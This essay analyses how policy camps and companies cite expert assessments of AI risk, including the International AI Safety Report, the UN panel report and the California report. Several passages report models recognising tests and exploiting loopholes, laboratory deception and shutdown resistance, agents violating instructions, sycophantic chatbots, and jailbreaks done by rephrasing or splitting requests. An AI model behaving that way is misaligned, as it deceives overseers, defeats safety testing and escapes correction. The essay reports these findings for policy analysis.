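# How Opposing Policy Camps Cite Expert Assessments of AI Risk

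## The reports and the ways politics uses expert evidence

An expert assessment of AI risk is a report in which a commissioned panel reviews published research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, then tells policymakers what the evidence supports and where specialists disagree. The panel generally runs no experiments of its own. Climate science has had such a panel since the 1980s, but the format is only a few years old for advanced AI. The main examples are the International AI Safety Report, which has appeared in several editions since May 2024; the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025; and the preliminary report that a United Nations panel released in July 2026.

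Campaigners for stricter rules, AI companies, people who doubt that AI threatens catastrophe, and governments all quote these reports, often to support a position they already held. Whether a quotation is fair depends on who wrote the text, the rules they wrote it under, and the words around the quotation.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, government representatives met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit. The nations present agreed to support a shared scientific report, and the British hosts commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government introduced the project at the summit as the "State of the Science" report and renamed it when announcing the advisory panel. The present title came later.

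The interim edition of May 2024 had 75 contributing experts and was ready for the next summit, in Seoul. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) acknowledges that the team worked in a hurry and left out important issues or covered them only briefly. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and ran to nearly 230 pages before the reference list, which probably helps to explain why people quote the summary. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts, ahead of a summit in India.

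Each edition has a cut-off date, which matters because AI changes quickly. The 2025 edition stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI shared early test results for o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including a puzzle benchmark that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so anyone who cites it in the autumn of 2026 is describing AI as it was most of a year earlier.

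The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. In 2026 the team limited the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel. The lack of a chapter on bias is therefore not evidence of whether experts still worry about it. Bengio calls AI's benefits "vast" but places them outside the scope as well. A critic who complains that the report dwells on dangers is therefore describing what it was commissioned to do. Presenting it as a verdict on AI as a whole, as an advocate might, claims more than the experts set out to deliver.

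### What government nominees may and may not do

Independent researchers write the reports. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures drawn up for the first report, gives the Chair the final say on scope, membership of the writing group, and content, including the wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN each nominated a member. Nominees meet, read drafts and comment. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a nominee who still objects may ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. No nominee has a veto, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

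The annex at the end of the interim edition (Bengio) records objections from only one nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He said the report's tone was "excessively negative" and could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which he thought might weaken its effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The body of the report did not have to change to address these objections.

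A country can nominate an expert to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel, and see that expert's comments taken up, without formally endorsing the finished report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and backs no policy or regulatory approach. A membership notice for the panel, however, gives nominees the task of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. Saif Khan, a US Commerce Department official, sat on the panel for the interim and 2025 editions. The United States is not on the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries, and it declined to endorse that edition.

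Companies have become more involved in the report over time. The interim team excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. By the 2025 edition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. Reviewers are not co-authors, since the writers decide which comments to adopt. Still, a company that quotes the report is often quoting a text it had a chance to criticise in draft. The same is true of people on opposite sides of the argument about catastrophe. Contributors to both full editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of it for years, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are well known for doubting it.

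### The rule against recommending policy

The 2024 procedures require the reports to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Bengio restates this rule in the 2025 edition, writing that the text should be highly relevant to policy without being prescriptive and that policymakers should choose how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. The report describes techniques that companies "can employ and regulators can require" but does not recommend them.

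The line between assessing evidence and recommending policy is not always clear. In the conclusion of the interim edition, Bengio and the contributors invoked the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that serious possible harm justifies action before proof, and drew from it an "urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on addressing the risks. This is a recommendation by most ordinary standards, though a mild one, since hardly anyone opposes consensus or research.

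The forewords are a bigger source of confusion for anyone checking quotations, because ministers write some of them. In the 2025 edition, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom say there will be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In the 2026 edition, India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data essential. These statements are politicians' positions and don't carry the expert panel's authority, even though they appear in the same reports as its findings.

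### The United Nations panel and the California report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and voted to appoint its 40 members in February 2026. The UN had received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. No nationality may hold more than two seats, and members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

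The panel's mandate is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", much like that of the International AI Safety Report. Its text differs from that report in breadth, with chapters on health, agriculture, child safety and culture as well as security, and in being presented as a broad consensus, though the panel notes that no member need endorse every point. A politician who writes that "40 experts agree" on a particular sentence is therefore claiming more agreement than the panel does. Here too, the accompanying material calls for action more directly than the assessment. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Secretary-General António Guterres urges leaders to act "without delay", but that appeal is his own and not the panel's.

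Some people dispute how independent the panel is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, but could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that left the working methods open. A week after the panel's preliminary report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had yet to show how it understands and secures its independence. The UN answers that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings do not need UN approval.

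In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help California find an approach to governing generative AI. A draft report followed in March 2025 and the final text in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles, several of which amount to policy proposals. They favour more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also count modelling, simulation and historical comparison as good evidence, along with harm already observed. But they decline to argue for or against any particular bill. Because the report supports these measures without endorsing a bill, both supporters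 and opponents of SB 53, the state law that followed, could easily cite it.

The three reports share some contributors. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio reviewed the California draft. At least four members of the UN panel besides Bengio have also worked on the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The panels also draw on an overlapping literature. Anyone who cites all three reports as separate confirmations is counting some of the same experts more than once. Agreement among the reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be, though the overlap is no reason to think the findings are wrong.

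### The evidence dilemma

The passage that matters most for the political argument is the one on what the reports call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities can advance quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about their risks takes time to gather. Policymakers therefore have to choose between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The wording differs from edition to edition, and even within an edition:

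| Passage | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025, key findings | measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary" | "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible" |
| Bengio, 2025, executive summary | measures "might prove unnecessary" | "could leave society vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly" |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026, executive summary | "entrenching ineffective interventions" | "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts" |
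| Bengio and colleagues, 2026, introduction | "ineffective or even harmful interventions" | "can leave societies vulnerable to potential risks" |
| United Nations, 2026, executive summary | none given | once the evidence exists, "it might be too late" |

The clearest change is in the middle column. In the 2025 wording, the worst that early action could do was waste effort. In the 2026 wording, it could do harm or lock in a measure that does not work. The strongest 2025 warning about delay, that waiting might make mitigation impossible, has no counterpart in the 2026 summary or introduction, although the 2025 executive summary was already milder than the key findings a few pages earlier. The 2026 wording is more useful to someone arguing for caution about regulation, and the 2025 key findings are more useful to someone arguing for urgency. The differences are small and may only reflect editing.

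Neither edition ranks the drawbacks of acting and waiting in these passages. To show how fast a risk can arrive, the 2025 text also cites cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It then describes a partial way out of the dilemma. Some companies and governments are building early-warning systems in which new evidence of a risk triggers a specific safeguard, and others require developers to show evidence of safety before release. Accounts that present the dilemma only as a choice between acting and waiting omit these measures.

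The UN panel uses the same term more narrowly, to cover the danger of acting too late but not the danger of acting too hastily. A campaigner who quotes the UN sentence accurately and in full will therefore convey only half of the dilemma.

### How the experts mark agreement and doubt

The 2024 procedures require the writers to state where consensus exists and to explain where and why experts disagree. One example is the treatment of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio reports "broad consensus" in the 2025 edition that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. He also reports that experts disagree about its likelihood within the next several years: some find it implausible, some find it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so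 severe. The summary doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, so a reader cannot tell whether "some" is a tenth of the field or half of it, and each camp can assume it is the larger one.

The 2025 finding on the pace of progress is that further advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". It is unusual for a large panel to agree that the range is wide. The 2026 team kept the range and tried to make it more specific, using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

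Agreement can also be about method. The 2025 edition records a "high-level consensus" that the risks of open-weight models, whose core components anyone may download, should be judged by marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to or takes away from the danger that existing tools and closed models already pose. This consensus does not settle whether a given model's marginal risk is large or small, but a writer could easily cite it as if it did.

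Some of the disagreement among experts is about politics rather than the technology. Bengio observed in the interim edition that experts often differ on the larger risks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take and how well those steps will work. If an expert rates a risk as low because she expects good regulation, her rating is weak evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

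### What it means to use evidence

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), by the American sociologist Carol Weiss, distinguishes seven senses in which research is "used". The textbook sense is problem-solving, in which research supplies the missing fact for a pending decision and the decision follows. In the political sense, people have already taken a stand that research is unlikely to change, and whichever side the findings suit cites them in support. In the tactical sense, what matters is that research is under way, for instance when an official answers a demand for action by pointing to a study in progress. Weiss did not consider political use improper unless it distorted the findings.

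The political scientist Christina Boswell distinguishes three uses of expert evidence in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy. In instrumental use, the evidence changes what is decided. In substantiating use, someone cites evidence to support a position they already hold. In legitimising use, a body raises its own standing by commissioning or citing experts, and what they find may hardly matter.

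The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of a school district deciding whether to open charter schools, which can illustrate all of these uses. The use is instrumental if the board reads a review of the research, learns that charter schools have done poorly in districts like its own, and drops the plan. It is substantiating if the board promised charter schools at the last election and attaches the review's favourable chapter to its announcement. It is legitimising if parents have been calling the board amateurish and it appoints a panel of professors mainly so that it can mention them at meetings. The same review could serve all these purposes.

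Slower effects are harder to detect. Carrie Conaway, recommending an earlier article by Weiss (1977), highlights its observation that officials use research less to find solutions than to understand a problem. If legislators have learned from the International AI Safety Report to think in terms of marginal risk or an evidence dilemma, the report has influenced them in a way that no single vote would reveal.

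### Selective and strategic citation

People who accuse an opponent of "cherry-picking" an expert report usually conflate two charges, selective citation and strategic citation. Selective citation is quoting the parts of a report that support one's position and omitting parts that count against it on the same point. Strategic citation is citing a report to win an argument or defend a decision, whether or not the quotation is fair. Anyone can check whether a citation is selective by comparing it with the report, but outsiders have to infer whether it is strategic, because that depends on the citer's purpose.

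Every quotation leaves something out, so a citation is selective only if it omits relevant findings on the same point. The 2025 passage on loss of control records a consensus about the systems of that time and a split over the next several years. A lobbyist opposing a law on future systems cites it selectively by quoting the consensus and omitting the split. A campaigner does the same by reporting that experts consider loss of control likely and leaving out those who consider it implausible. Neither has to mention the report's material on copyright, which is a separate point.

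Suppose the lobbyist reads the full passage to a committee, including every "some", and then argues that a risk on which experts are so divided is a poor basis for a statute. Her citation is strategic because she is using it to win, but it is also fair because she quotes the passage in full. A campaigner could read out the same words and argue that a risk some experts call likely is reason enough to legislate. A citation can also be unfair without being strategic, as when a journalist with no stake in the outcome quotes half the evidence dilemma because only half fits in a hundred-word article.

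## How advocates of stronger safety rules cite the reports

People who want stronger safety rules for AI have an argument that doesn't depend on catastrophe being likely. They cite a review of the evidence that describes serious risks and weak safeguards. Over 100 experts helped produce it, including government nominees and some well-known doubters of catastrophe. Advocates say governments can therefore no longer dismiss the concern as fringe, even if they choose to do nothing.

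Much of the 2026 International AI Safety Report supports advocates of stronger safety rules. Bengio and colleagues write that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They describe technical safeguards as improving but still limited, since users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Most risk management remains voluntary. In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel adds that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Advocates can fairly cite these passages to show that their worry is respectable, but they run into difficulties when they need the reports to show more than that.

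### Reactions to the Paris summit, February 2025

The French hosts of the AI Action Summit gave the first full edition little prominence, and several advocates defended it. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, called it "well done" in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* and said France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". He wanted governments to press companies to define thresholds at which a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, build the capacity to test for them, and plan what to do when a model crosses one.

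His summary keeps the report's wide range of possible speeds for future progress. He then cites "scientific evidence of emerging risks to national security as AI capabilities grow", giving hacking, biological attacks and AI permanently escaping human control as examples. He leaves out both findings that Bengio had reported on loss of control, which were that there was consensus that existing systems were not capable of it, but disagreement about the next several years. This is selective, but only mildly, because "as AI capabilities grow" makes it fairly clear that he means future systems.

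He also writes that "we don't have much time", which doesn't follow from a range that includes slow progress. But when he argues for urgency at the end of the piece, he relies on the pace of the previous two years and on predictions by the heads of leading AI companies, not on the report.

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet claimed more broadly that the report had "summarised the scientific consensus on the risks posed by AI". They wanted future summits to have two tracks, one for frontier AI, or failing that, a new forum inspired by the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology. They also saw potential for a UK-EU "AI risk management bloc".

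"Consensus" is the wrong word for much of the report. The report contains several expert views on loss of control, but a minister who had read only the commentary would expect one. The word is probably shorthand, and Campos later reviewed the 2026 edition informally. Still, it leaves out the disagreement that an opponent would point to first.

### "The minimum we all agree on"

Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, went further and argued that what the panel agreed on understates its members' worry. Presenting its report at a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, she called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". She reasoned that 40 people from different backgrounds who have to agree don't drift towards the most alarming claim. She used this argument to tell governments that they still had time to act, but didn't name a measure they should adopt.

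The reasoning works only if all 40 members accept a statement, because then none of them can be less worried than it implies. But members need not endorse every point, so on some points members may be less worried than the text implies, and others more. Ressa also said that the panel built "toward the center", which seems a better description than "floor" because negotiation can remove reassuring sentences as well as alarming ones.

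Ressa told the same briefing that AI progress is accelerating. In the United Nations executive summary, the panel calls progress rapid and "in some areas accelerating". A few pages later, it writes that measurements show accelerating capabilities, without limiting the claim to some areas. Ressa's statement goes further than the first passage but is consistent with the second.

### Capability and harm

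An AI system that does something dangerous in a test has not yet hurt anyone. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mostly keep capability and harm apart, and the distance between them varies a good deal from risk to risk:

| Risk | What AI systems can do | What has happened outside tests | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Criminal and state-associated groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders benefit more |
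| Manipulation | In experiments, AI text can change beliefs as well as human text does | Some documented use, "not yet widespread" | Whether use will grow as capabilities improve |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions | Developers added safeguards to new models; the summary mentions no attack | How far material barriers still stop an attacker |
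| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and find loopholes | None; current systems "lack the capabilities" | Whether tests are missing dangerous capabilities |

An advocate can therefore speak of documented misuse in cybersecurity, but for biological weapons can speak only of a capability and of developers' precautions.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree on limits that AI must not cross, blurs this distinction. Its signatories write that some advanced systems have "already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". There is evidence for both. Laboratory experiments have shown deception, and the UN panel later reported that sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what a user already believes, had been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. But pairing the two words suggests that the deception caused the harm,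 and the sentence does not mention laboratory experiments.

The signatories also say that "many experts" warn that keeping meaningful human control will become increasingly difficult. They name no report in either sentence, so they can't be accused of misquoting one, but readers can't find out how many experts they mean.

Ressa was more careful with similar evidence. At the July briefing she said that AI systems had been shown to deceive and to resist shutdown "in laboratory settings", which is how the panel describes the shutdown finding. Wildeford writes of emerging risks, so he doesn't treat capability as harm either. The laboratory setting doesn't mean the behavior is harmless, though. The panel also writes that evidence is accumulating of AI agents violating instructions, and it doesn't limit that remark to experiments.

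### "Cannot be ruled out"

In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This means the developers' tests did not rule out the danger, whose probability could still be one in a thousand or one in two. The tests therefore do not support the claim that AI will probably help amateurs build weapons.

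In his statement for the July 2026 launch, Bengio merges two points that the UN panel makes separately in its report. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* quotes him as saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He doesn't say that catastrophe is likely. In the executive summary, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a narrower claim, since an agent that deletes a file against orders has violated instructions without causing a catastrophe. In the same paragraph, the panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

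Ressa's statement in the same article is the clearest case of "may" turning into "will". If the world stays on its present course, she said, "humanity will fail to realize the gains it promises". In the executive summary, the panel says only that economic gains and their fair distribution "are not automatic". She added that the risks, including those "to our species", are "too high". The executive summary refers to catastrophic outcomes but doesn't mention extinction. Calling the risks "too high" is also a judgement about how much risk to accept, which the panel's mandate leaves to governments.

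The most confident forecasts tend not to be backed by an expert panel. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a blog post from February 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that US Vice President JD Vance intended to take "the path that gets us all killed". Mowshowitz presents this as his own conclusion, so it doesn't misrepresent any expert assessment, though readers may find it overwrought.

### From a finding to a policy

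Neither panel recommends a policy, so an advocate who uses the findings to support one needs a further premise, such as one about how much risk is tolerable or who should pay to reduce it. Advocates can fairly add such a premise if they do so openly and don't present the policy as something the experts found.

Campos and Touzet base their case for a new forum on the history of nuclear diplomacy, and Wildeford bases his case for thresholds on his view of what summits are for. None of them claims that the report recommends a forum or thresholds. Wildeford's proposal resembles the early-warning systems described in the 2025 edition, so he could fairly have cited the report as evidence that his idea exists in practice, but not as evidence that governments should demand it.

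Secretary-General António Guterres presented the same report in two ways on the same day. At the United Nations briefing, he told governments that "my message" was "do not wait". In the written statement that Capital FM carried, he attributed the urgency to the report, saying "Its message is clear" and "the cost of waiting is rising". The panel writes that evidence may arrive too late and calls governments' decisions "increasingly urgent", but the executive summary contains no estimate of that cost or of how fast it is rising. The spoken version is more accurate. Guterres wanted shared international rules, a policy too general to conflict with much in the report.

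At the briefing, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before release. Bengio replied that it was not the panel's role to make recommendations, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized". Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it stayed out of policy. An advocate who claimed that the panel supported such a body would contradict both co-chairs.

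The February 2026 edition prompted a different kind of argument, one that makes almost no use of the report's findings. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the newsletter equitablefutures, cited the US "refusal to back this report" and a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws as evidence of a strategy of "No constraints. At any level." It defended state regulation, with Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination as the example. Since the 2026 edition doesn't cover bias, a government's view of the report doesn't commit it to supporting or opposing the Colorado law. The refusal and the order may well share a motive, but the report is not evidence that they do.

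### The comparison with the climate panel

In response to the Paris AI summit, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a comparison that Mowshowitz reprinted. Casper asked readers to imagine that the 2015 Paris climate summit had become an "Energy Action Summit", raised millions for fossil fuels, "ignored IPCC reports" (the IPCC is the UN's climate panel) and produced an agreement that didn't mention climate change. Casper belongs to the writing group of the 2026 AI report, so he is also defending a project he has worked on.

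This is an argument from authority. Such arguments can be reasonable because most ministers can't judge a paper on AI evaluation themselves, so they have to rely on people who can. How much weight the argument deserves depends on what the experts agree about.

The comparison is fairly sound as a complaint about how the summit treated its own evidence. Governments set up both reviews to inform international decisions, and ignoring such a review is odd whatever it concludes. The comparison is much weaker if it suggests that AI catastrophe is as well established as climate change. In the assessment that preceded the 2015 summit, the IPCC judged it "extremely likely" (defined as a probability of at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The 2025 AI report gives a range of expert opinion on loss of control, but no probability.

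The AI reports do contain firm statements, but mostly about other things. Bengio and colleagues write that capabilities are improving, that most experts expect this to continue, and that safeguards have significant gaps. They also write that the contributors "differ on some points" but all share a belief in "constructive and transparent scientific discourse". Sharing that belief doesn't commit anyone to a view of the risks.

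Governments also play different roles in the two processes. They approve the IPCC's summary line by line. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, but it also makes the summary hard for a government to disown afterwards. Governments don't approve the AI reports this way, so an advocate can't tell a minister that his own government approved the sentence being quoted.

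Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set out competing views and state its confidence in each finding, instead of presenting what they call a "smoothed broad consensus". They also note that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. This reliance counts against the description by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, of the realities he cites in the United Nations press release as "independently verified", and "independently reviewed" would be safer. Tucker and colleagues misquote the panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member "is expected to" do so, which leaves open that some members endorse all of it.

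The institution's name can also add authority. Massoud (2026) reported the panel's findings under the headline *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, although the panel states that its report does not represent the views of the United Nations.

### Quoting Bengio

Bengio chairs one panel, co-chairs the other, and argues publicly in his own name for stronger precautions. His statements may therefore summarise the work of a hundred people or express his own opinion, and the wording often doesn't show which. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", so his views and the report's findings can't be assumed to match.

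In his launch statement for that edition, reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio said that the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to implement effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge". The report's executive summary describes safeguards as "improving" but limited. The two are compatible, but a campaigner who quotes the launch statement as a finding of the report leaves out the improvement. The wording is stronger still on the UN web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, where the "central warning" is that safeguards "cannot keep pace". A careful writer would attribute the launch statement to Bengio and use "the report finds" only for sentences in the report.

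It is harder to tell whether live remarks represent the panel or only the speaker. At the July United Nations briefing, Bengio declined to recommend anything and later said of AI's effects on journalism that "we can change the rules and steer the technology". He didn't say whether he was speaking for the panel. Ressa told journalists she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she suggested that they take the matter to the public if governments failed to act.

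## How AI companies and trade associations cite the reports

The businesses that cite the reports have different interests in regulation. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to follow any new rules for the most advanced models. Trade associations represent a broad membership, much of which buys AI or builds on it. Law firms and software vendors can gain from regulation, because clients with new obligations need advice and products. A developer and a vendor can therefore draw opposite conclusions about regulation from the same passage.

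### The case for flexible standards

The best industry argument starts from the weakness of safety testing. Suppose a legislature requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a named test. Within a year, most new models may score close to 100%, so the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Some models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. The 60% threshold would stay in the statute until legislators amended it, whereas a standards body or a company could replace the test in months.

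The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) supports most of these premises. It describes how benchmarks become "saturated" in this way, and it calls the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict usefulness or risk after release an "evaluation gap". It also says that best practices for technical safeguards "are not yet established". Its warning about "entrenching ineffective interventions" fits the imagined statute well.

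Companies made the same argument a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the US government that the science of AI safety and security "is still nascent" and asked it to fund more research. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) argued that technical standards may be better than legal thresholds because they "better keep pace with the technical state of the art".

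Immature testing is a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a weaker one against legal duties in general. A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents without naming any test. Immature testing also undermines the voluntary alternative. Companies' own safety plans rely on "if-then commitments", under which a company adds safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous capability. If the test misses the capability, the commitment never takes effect.

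Bengio and colleagues also write that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary and that the pace of development can push them to put speed before risk management. Both points favour some outside oversight. But the researchers think it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws in California, the EU and South Korea will affect companies' practices or actual risks, so neither side can yet cite the laws' results as support.

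### Submissions to the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025, shortly after the first full edition appeared, the US government invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. The White House science office ran the consultation through NITRD, a federal research programme, which said the plan was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. OpenAI and Google replied on 13 March.

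Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed a partnership between companies and the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would get relief from state laws on frontier model security. He counted 781 AI-related bills already introduced in the states that year. His proposals on regulation never mention the International AI Safety Report. He acknowledges risks without citing it, asking the government to share classified intelligence on threats that frontier models make worse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

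Google complained that policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the costs of misguided regulation. Its proposals for a federal AI framework don't mention the report either, and their footnotes all concern patents. Google wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models and regulators to intervene only where "demonstrably necessary".

The companies' audience is a more likely reason for omitting the report than unfamiliarity with it. An administration asking how to preserve American dominance would probably not be persuaded by a British-backed review of risks. Google, at least, probably knew the report, because Google DeepMind had reviewed the 2025 edition. Both companies also cited Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, the meeting for which the experts had prepared their report.

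Neither company cites the report, which is different from citing it selectively, and neither misrepresents the panel. But the omission weakened their own case, because the 2025 edition warned that early measures "might prove unnecessary". To quote that warning fairly, they would have had to quote the danger of delay as well.

OpenAI has since changed its position on voluntary rules. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", citing a "new chapter in AI capabilities", and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts. OpenAI still supports overriding state laws that cover the same frontier risks, but its policy agenda now makes this conditional on a comprehensive federal framework that includes government evaluations of the most capable models.

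### Microsoft's reading of the first full edition

Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's delegation to Paris, wrote in the company's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* that the report "deserves close review" by everyone who wants to harness advanced AI. She thought it should compel companies and others to invest in research that closes the evidence gaps and improves safeguards. She also wanted a "tight feedback loop" between the report, government safety institutes and developers' internal frameworks, and used Microsoft's own framework as the example.

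All of this is compatible with the 2025 text, which describes many gaps. Crampton quotes no findings, so she isn't quoting selectively. But she treats the gaps only as a reason for more research and doesn't mention regulation. The experts also described governments that require developers to show evidence of safety before release, which is another possible response to the same gaps.

Anthropic used the draft California report similarly. The company noted that many of the report's recommendations matched its existing practice, but it also supported a government role in transparency.

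### Twelve safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will test its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that each would write one. On 22 April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a series of reports on these frameworks. In the announcement, it counted 12 published frameworks and called them evidence of "a growing industry consensus on responsible development practices".

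The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report compares frameworks from the same 12 companies. Bengio and colleagues write that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. An advocate of self-regulation who left out "or updated" would exaggerate that year's activity, because Anthropic had announced its first framework in September 2023.

When several developers couldn't rule out a dangerous capability in new models in 2025, they added extra safeguards because of their voluntary commitments. This is better evidence for self-regulation than the number of documents, because it shows that at least some commitments affected how companies released their products without an order from a court or regulator.

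However, the frameworks cover different risks and prescribe different responses. The comparison in the 2026 edition, which describes them as they stood in late 2025, includes these six:

| Company | Risks covered | Response at the highest level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Stop development |
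| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination | Detailed risk assessment, approved by a committee |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons; loss of control | Stronger safeguards for high-risk scenarios |
| Cohere | Malicious use, including child sexual exploitation; harm in ordinary use | Extra mitigations suited to the system and its use |

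Critics of self-regulation can point out that only two of these six companies commit to halting development at the highest level. NVIDIA's framework requires approval by an "independent committee", but the example it gives is the company's own AI ethics committee. xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores, so they are open to the same saturation problem that companies raise against fixed legal thresholds.

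Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of the frameworks "uncertain". Outside assessments of compliance are scarce, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audits exist. The frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

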